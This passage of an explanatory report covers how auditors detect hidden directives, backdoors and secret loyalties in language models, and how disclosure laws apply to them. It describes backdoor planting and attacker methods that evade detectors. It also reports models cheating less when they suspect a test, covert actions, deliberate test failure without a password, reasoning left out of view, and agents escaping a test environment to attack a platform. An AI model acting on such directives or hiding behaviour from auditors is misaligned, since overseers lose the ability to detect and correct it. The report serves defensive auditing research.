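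Eggen and colleagues also describe a more direct approach by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient method can find a trigger for these backdoors, even with access to the weights, but inspecting the weights may still reveal that a backdoor exists.

### Kaneko's reply

In all these constructions, the attacker chooses the weights or the random numbers, which an outsider who only poisons training data can't do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an outsider can't get the same protection for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers.

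Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker has a set $S$ of example inputs, each labelled with its value of $V$. The poisoned data pairs the triggers with the unwanted behaviour and the other inputs with normal answers. Training on this data produces the model $\text{Train}(S)$. Finally, $B(M, x)$ is 1 if model $M$ shows the unwanted behaviour on input $x$. The lemma states that

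$$
h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)
$$

is itself an efficient learner for the rule $V$, with an error of

$$
\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]
$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail to activate the backdoor and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs that activate it by mistake.

The proof starts from the fact that a successful attack makes the model misbehave on triggers and behave normally on other inputs. Running the model and watching for misbehaviour therefore tests whether an input is a trigger, and the test is wrong only when the backdoor malfunctions. If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and activates on 2% of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, the test is wrong 6% of the time. The training used no information about the rule except the labels, so a defender with equally many labelled examples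 from the same source can repeat it and get an equally good test.

A rule too hard for any efficient method to learn can't be planted through poisoned labels, because the model would have to learn it too. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it, and if it is in the weights, the model can only have learned it from the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each one to reply with a fixed hostile phrase to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same model to identify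 triggers, using the same number of labelled lists. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training on data that included 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
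| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples under the hard rule, but they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule isn't secure by cryptographic standards, but the experiment shows that ordinary training fails to learn it for both attacker and defender.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was 86% for sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for the word pattern, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

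### Where would the examples come from?

Kaneko's reply assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko acknowledges this, and claims only that reconstructing a rule from such examples is no harder than planting it. The examples might come from deliberate testing or from an investigation after an incident.

Collecting enough triggers could be very hard. In the experiment with number lists, half of all inputs were triggers. If only one conversation in a million contains a trigger, a defender would need about 10 billion conversations to collect 10,000 triggers. A chatbot that gives 24 billion answers a week would produce that many in about three days, but an outside auditor wouldn't normally have access to them. Someone would also have to recognise the triggered answers, which is easy if the model replies with a fixed hostile phrase but much harder if it recommends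 a slightly worse hotel.

In another experiment, Kaneko tested whether a defender could generate the examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of one to ten chosen strings, all of which had to appear in the text. An existing search tool called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the hostile phrase to look for, which a real defender might not know.

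A reconstructed rule also has limited uses. It can classify an input but can't necessarily produce a trigger. If a trigger occurs once in a million conversations and the rule wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, it will raise about 50,000 false alarms for each real trigger. A defender who knows what the bad behaviour looks like can already test an input without the rule, by running the suspect model on it in isolation. The rule is most useful for blocking triggers before they reach the model, if it is accurate enough.

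The lemma doesn't cover every kind of poisoned data either. It requires the training examples to be the same kind of inputs as those the backdoor later acts on. That doesn't seem to be true of inductive backdoors, such as the one that learns from examples about Austrian cakes and concerts in January and then recommends Austrian banks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

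Their simplest example is a program, $P$, that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$ safely, choose a random number $u$ and use the program three times:

$$
(x + u) + (y - u) = x + y
$$

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1%. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 12 + 7 gains almost nothing, because the defender rarely asks for it directly.

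The same idea works for some prediction models. Suppose the right answers follow a linear formula, in which each input value adds a fixed amount per unit. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input being checked, queries the model on both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the right answer for the input being checked. Taking the median estimate over many such pairs removes the influence of occasional corrupted answers. This method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values, so it can take much less work than training a new model.

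Accuracy suffers, however. In the basic version, a model with 100 input values must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee answers within one unit. An improved version by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues loses less accuracy if the errors in the true data are harmless noise. They also have methods for polynomial formulas and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

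All these methods require the right answers to have a known mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one for a language model's answers. For example, the best hotel for a family in Vienna can't be calculated from recommendations for other, randomly chosen trips. The methods also assume that the model is accurate on most inputs, so they wouldn't correct a slant that affects most of its answers.

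A simpler defence, called smoothing, adds random noise to several copies of an input and combines the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target.

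### What this means for outsiders and developers

An outsider who poisons public text has to plant a rule that the model can learn from examples. If Kaneko's conditions hold, a defender with enough examples can learn it too. The outsider's best protection is that defenders don't have those examples yet, but one well-documented incident could supply them. The reconstruction theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor before such an incident.

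A developer, or an insider who can write to the weights, can also add a signature check, which black-box tests cannot rule out no matter how many questions the auditors ask. This gives auditors a mathematical reason to want the weights, in addition to the practical one. Inspecting them would expose the simple signature check, but no theorem guarantees that it would expose every backdoor. Nor has anyone proved that a developer could, without obfuscation, hide a backdoor in an ordinary large language model from a full inspection.

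Obfuscation can make it infeasible to recognise a trigger even when it arrives. Kaneko cites a proof of this by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses the model's function directly. The same work shows that defenders can efficiently recognise triggers if the attacker must choose from a class of functions that is efficient to learn.

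## How well do audits find hidden directives?

The mathematical limits apply to backdoors that an attacker has carefully constructed. An auditor could in principle find most other directives, but would have to test enough inputs or know where to look.

### Random tests

If a directive acts on a fraction $p$ of prompts, a tester who tries $n$ random prompts will miss it with probability

$$
(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}
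$$

Suppose a hidden directive acts on one prompt in a million. A tester who tries 100,000 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. If users send a billion prompts a day, the directive will act about 1,000 times a day. The tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and users send that many in less than five minutes.

The tester also has to recognise the altered answer. If an automatic grader spots one altered answer in ten, the tester needs 30 million prompts. If the grader also wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 10,000, it will flag about 3,000 ordinary answers along with the three altered ones.

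These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Matsuoka points out that a trigger can combine several circumstances, which makes it very hard to test every combination. If a directive takes effect only when the model has a particular tool, tests in an ordinary chat window will never trigger it.

### Testing a list of suspects

An auditor can do much better by guessing whom a directive might serve and testing for loyalty to each candidate in turn. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee argues that the list of candidates is short. He counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in adversary states, in the US and in allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to the training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

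Suppose the auditor also lists 100 conditions that might activate a loyalty, such as a topic or the user's profession, and runs 20 tests for each pair of principal and condition. The second row of the table covers a loyalty that needs two of those conditions at once, which gives 4,950 combinations.

| Conditions | Test runs for 25 principals | Test runs for 2,000 principals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single conditions | 50,000 | 4 million |
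| 4,950 combinations of two | 2.5 million | 198 million |

If each run costs 10 cents, including grading, the first row comes to $5,000 and $400,000. A large AI company could easily afford either. The most expensive search in the table would cost about $20 million.

Twenty runs are enough to catch a loyalty that appears often, but a weaker one is harder to distinguish from false alarms. In tests of Lamerton and Roger's model, for example, apparent evidence of loyalty appeared about 18% of the time for the real principal and 5% for other politicians. If an auditor flagged every pair of principal and condition that gave such evidence in at least four of 20 runs, they would catch a loyalty with an 18% rate about half the time, but would also flag 1.6% of pairs with no loyalty. With 25 principals and 100 conditions, that means about 40 false alarms. The auditor could retest each of those pairs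 200 times, which would take another 8,000 runs, so false alarms make the search longer but don't make it unworkable.

The arithmetic therefore supports Banerjee on the number of principals. The conditions are harder to deal with, because an auditor can't be sure that the list includes the right one. Banerjee expects a secret loyalty to require fairly specific and predictable misbehaviour, so the auditor could stage the few situations that matter most, such as a chance to help the principal seize power. That seems reasonable for a loyalty meant to bring about a coup, but it helps less with commercial directives, because almost any company could pay for a favourable recommendation.

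Banerjee also says that the tests would have to be highly realistic, and this is becoming harder to achieve.

### Suspicion of being tested

An auditor can use tests to draw conclusions about a model's behaviour in real use only by assuming either that the model can't tell the two apart or that the difference doesn't affect what it does.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, has found reasons to doubt the first assumption. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had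 expected.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion matters by having an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts of its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the suspicion appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the choices changed. Readers of its safety document can't tell whether the model would have behaved slightly worse, much worse, or no worse without the suspicion.

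A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, varied only one sentence and calls the results very tentative.

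The other experiment changed what models wrote about being tested in their reasoning. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises this work on OpenAI reasoning models from 2025. Removing statements that showed awareness of a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, this is better evidence that suspecting a test causes good behaviour than a correlation between the two would be.

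None of these models had a planted directive, as far as anyone knows, but the same effect would make a directive harder to find. If suspicion made a model act on a hidden loyalty less often, by the same factor as it reduced Fable 5.2's cheating, an auditor would need about five times as many tests to see the behavior the same number of times. If the model considered that it might be in a test 96% of the time, and always held back when it did, the auditor would need 25 times as many. The search with 25 principals and 100 conditions would then take 1.25 million runs instead of 50,000.

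A model's suspicion that it is being watched matters more for some directives than for others. A fixed-trigger backdoor responds to its trigger whether or not anyone is watching, unless the attacker has trained it to do otherwise. An always-active loyalty is more sensitive to suspicion because the model judges for itself when it is safe to act.

Auditors can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but models increasingly solve problems without writing the steps down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when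 instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

### An auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which reports the best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective.

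Marks and colleagues began with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in reinforcement learning. According to one document, for example, these graders gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of the biases and not to admit doing so. The model learned a general objective of getting high scores from the graders, whether or not this helped the user. It even exploited biases that it had seen in the documents but had not been trained to exploit.

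Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally representing one concept. If a feature connected with reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, the auditor has a lead.

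This is good evidence that a skilled team with full access can find an objective it knows nothing about in advance. But the game used only one model, and only one team lacked that access and might have failed for other reasons. The game also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data. The data was unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. A real attacker could delete such documents after training.

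Later work suggests that auditors don't need the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models to translate a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. The first model describes the activity, and the second tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. When AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those without it, and they could succeed without seeing the training data.

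Using the same tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods.

### AuditBench

One model is too few to show which methods work in general. *AuditBench*, published by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when an auditor asks about them directly. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how much each tool helps.

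The agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those that used another model to write varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but less than their results in separate tests suggested. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool may produce the right clue without the agent recognising it or knowing what to do next.

This seems to contradict the auditing game, in which the team without internal access failed, and Lamerton and Roger's experiment, in which black-box methods found nothing without the politician's name. The kind of behaviour being tested probably explains much of the difference. Excessive deference to users can appear in almost any conversation, so varied prompts are likely to reveal it. Those prompts could easily leave out anyone who would activate the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models.

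The training method also made a large difference. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. The model in the auditing game had learned about the graders' biases from documents, so the teams' three successes out of three may overstate how well they would do against other attackers. Training the *AuditBench* models more thoroughly not to confess made them even harder to audit.

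### Probes

A model that follows a directive only under some condition has to compute whether that condition holds. An auditor with the weights can look for that computation in the model's internal activity.

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. The activity at one layer of the model is a list of numbers, $h$, and the probe gives each number a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$
\text{score} = w \cdot h
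$$

One way to choose the weights $w$ is to ask the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", record its activity once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtract one recording from the other. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on models from *Sleeper Agents*. More than 99% of the time, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it.

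An auditor can build such a probe without knowing the trigger. But the probe responds only to prompts that contain the trigger, so it can't help an auditor who never happens to write one. It is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where an attacker will eventually send the trigger.

A signal that detects a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it either. Harabor and colleagues found this in November 2026 when they tried to switch backdoors off with probes of this kind.

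### A scanner for triggers

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), tries to recover the trigger itself. Models tend to memorise unusual training examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, searches them for recurring strings, and tests each string for signs of a backdoor. One sign is that a trigger's words receive an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weights earlier words when the model predicts the next one.

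The scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) treats this as the best published result for a method that runs the suspect model.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The rate matters a great deal to anyone who scans many models. If a website hosted 100,000 models, one in 1,000 were poisoned, and the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones, it would flag about 88 poisoned models and about 2,000 clean ones.

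The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested it on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. If a directive makes the model respond to a meaning instead of a fixed string, the scanner may have no string to recover.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

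Haselhorst and colleagues use a different approach that doesn't require a fixed trigger or any guess about the hidden behaviour. The auditor takes a related model believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for prompts where they still differ.

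If $h_l^{S}(x)$ is the suspect's activity at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and $h_l^{R}(x)$ is the trained reference model's, one measure of the difference is

$$
s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{R}(x) \cdot h_l^{S}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{R}(x)\rVert \, \lVert h_l^{S}(x)\rVert}\right)
$$

Each term is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The most useful property of this score is that it also rises for prompts that are only close to the trigger. One test model had a backdoor that activated when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sorted their test prompts into 518 groups by subject, and ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first even though they didn't activate the backdoor. An auditor who saw this would know which subject to investigate.

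The table shows how well the method ranked the groups for five of the twelve suspect models. A score of 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Odd reply to an obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Slanted policy advice for people who say they work for the federal government | 0.62 | 0.31 |
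| Hostile reply to a fixed marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Political censorship in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method did worst on DeepSeek's censorship, where it placed no relevant group in the top ten. This was the only behaviour in this table that came from a commercial developer instead of researchers.

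The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had specified a few of the prompt groups for being close to a trigger, although the AI model that wrote the prompts wasn't told about any backdoor. The method also finds only directives that ordinary prompts don't activate. If a model slants its answers on common subjects, the reference model will learn the slant too, and the difference between the two models will disappear.

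### Does the auditor need to know the goal?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. A normal model contains countless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, it switches languages when a user asks for an answer in Spanish. A search for any input that sharply changes a model's behaviour would therefore produce very many harmless results.

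Haselhorst and colleagues' method partly addresses this objection. A clean model also switches to Spanish on request, so it shouldn't differ much from the suspect model on such prompts. But the method requires a clean model closely related to the suspect. The auditor of a company's newest model may not have one, particularly if the directive entered during pretraining.

Even auditors who know a backdoor's goal can't reliably find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six original models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One goal was to make the model comply with harmful requests. Two methods that search automatically for prompts with this effect found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger, because there are many ways to make a model comply. A third method, which also measured how sharply each word interfered with the weights responsible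 for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

It was much easier to see that something was wrong with the models. Many had become easier to jailbreak in general, and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by up to 10 percentage points. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a similar benchmark and also reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. These side effects may be less common in real attacks. Hughes and colleagues think a company would be unlikely to release a model with such visible damage, so an attacker would have to plant the backdoor more carefully.

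Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to a trigger based on meaning, such as the current year. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar's method finds part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. It applies to models that somebody has fine-tuned from a known original. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect to get a table of changes, $\Delta W$. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular word, the changes should have an unusually large effect on the numbers that represent that word. For word $k$, with representation $x_k$, the size of the effect is

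$$
\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x_k \rVert
$$

Ranking words by this number doesn't work, because any fine-tuning affects some words more than others. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models, their rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The solution is to measure the same effect in several clean fine-tuned models and calculate

$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

where $\mu(k)$ is the average for that word among clean models and $s(k)$ is its standard deviation. Suppose a common word scores 10.0 in the suspect, compared with a clean average of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its $z$ is only 0.4. A rare word that scores 4.0, compared with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has a $z$ of 10 and goes to the top of the list.

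Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new backdoors. In all 14 ordinary cases, the method ranked part of the trigger phrase first among about 50,000 possible words and word fragments. The auditor could then test phrases containing that word or fragment.

The models in those cases had only about 360 million parameters, while Rakuten AI 3.0 is nearly 2,000 times larger. Khilar cites a related method that perfectly distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also looks for particular words, so it may miss a directive that depends on a broader circumstance, such as a user's political views.

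An auditor who finds a trace of a backdoor in a model's weights may not be able to remove the backdoor by changing those weights. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also tested what an attacker who knows the method could do, and found two general approaches that reduced the method's success to zero while letting the attacker keep the backdoor fully effective.

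Haselhorst and colleagues' method held up better, but they tested an informed attacker only on the Harry Potter backdoor. Attempts to hide the backdoor reduced how often it worked from always to at most 48% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top 5% of groups would have missed it. An attacker whose model serves millions of people might accept a directive that works about half the time.

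A developer can make this harder by using several unrelated methods. The developer can also restrict who knows the details, as Davidson suggests, but outsiders will find it harder to trust methods they can't examine.

### Anthropic's view of its own tools

Few of these tests involved models close in size to the leading commercial ones. Anthropic can examine its own models directly, and its assessment in December 2026 was mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

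Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Those investigators already know which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden directive doesn't.

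Lindsey expects the need for such tools to grow as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Smaller improvements may also help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing the individual units of a fine-tuned model with those of its original can help an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method doesn't require training a separate tool to interpret the units.

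The table shows what auditors have found with different levels of access. Outsiders usually have only the first level, unless the developer has released the weights.

| Access | What auditors found | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations only** | Many of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, but not the objective in Marks and colleagues' game, nor the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models without the politician's name | 70 billion parameters |
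| **Weights** | 36 of 41 poisoned models, with Microsoft's scanner | 14 billion |
| **Weights and a known goal** | The planted trigger 42% of the time, with the best method that Hughes and colleagues tried | Part of a set of models with up to 70 billion |
| **Weights and a related clean model** | Subjects close to the trigger, with Haselhorst and colleagues' method | 9 billion |
| **Weights, the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions** | Part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, with Khilar's method | About 360 million |
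| **Weights and training data** | The hidden objective, by all three teams with this access in Marks and colleagues' game | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) |
| **A developer's access to its own commercial model** | Unspoken suspicion of being tested, but no planted directive | Claude Mythos 5.2 (size unpublished) |

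## Would disclosure rules bring a hidden directive to light?

Auditors do best when they have a model's weights and training data, which most outsiders never get. Governments can also require the developer to disclose what it knows about its own model. Three sets of such rules are in force in December 2026: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and the US rules for federal agencies that buy AI. None of them requires a developer to state outright whether its model has a hidden directive. Whether they could still reveal one depends on what they do require and on whether anyone at the company knows about the directive.

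### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

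The summary is meant mainly for people whose work or personal data may be in the training set. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists copyright and data protection among the rights the summary should help people exercise. In its slides, the EU AI Office (2025) calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. According to PYMNTS, developers list the public and private datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of data taken. Smaller companies list the top 5%.

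Under *Article 53* of the Act, developers must give companies that build on their models separate documentation that provides a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write this documentation or the version for authorities, unless the model is one of the most advanced.

Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *LawAI Research Notes II*, a memo that compares audit rules, describes the Code's Model Report, which draws on outside evaluations of the model and outside reviews of the company's security.

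The AI Office can check what providers tell it by demanding documents and obtaining access to a model, and it can order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers, as well as for refusing to answer.

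### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights from tampering by insiders and outsiders. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

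All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A loyalty that could lead a model to sabotage a power grid might qualify, but SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose a slant in answers about elections, because that falls outside the definition.

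The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a loyalty an employee had planted in its model, before it hurt anyone, would therefore usually have no duty to report it. It would have to report it if the model deceived the company to escape monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

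These thresholds have already excluded a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The next month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

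### Federal purchasing rules

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, comes closest to a ban on hidden directives. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Their developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

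The second principle resembles the three tests for a hidden directive, since it covers an effect on behaviour that somebody chose and that users can't see. But it applies only to partisan and ideological judgments, so it wouldn't cover a directive to insert flaws into code or to favour a hotel chain. Dishonest hotel advice might breach the first principle, though.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides, and a way to report biased outputs from every vendor. They may ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor knew about the censorship in a product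 built on a Chinese model, an honest answer about those changes would disclose it.

The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. It doesn't bind them when they buy national security systems or use models under a free open-source licence, though it encourages them to apply the principles in both cases. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract.

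Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force until 11 December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

### Why a published policy doesn't describe the weights

Some developers also publish documents voluntarily, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution, and the system prompts for Grok and for Claude's own apps.

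A policy describes what a company wants from its model, but a model with a hidden exception to that policy can do just as well in training as one without. A policy that described Lamerton and Roger's original models would also have seemed to fit the loyal versions in ordinary conversations.

Someone can also change the model without changing the policy. Two companies could publish the same promise of neutrality on elections, while one trains its model only on clean data and the other unknowingly includes a few hundred poisoned documents. Reading their policies wouldn't reveal which model was trained on the poisoned documents.

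A published system prompt is better evidence because the prompt is part of the model's input. If the published copy matches the one in use, readers can rule out a directive in that text, but they learn nothing about whether there is one in the weights.

### Four cases

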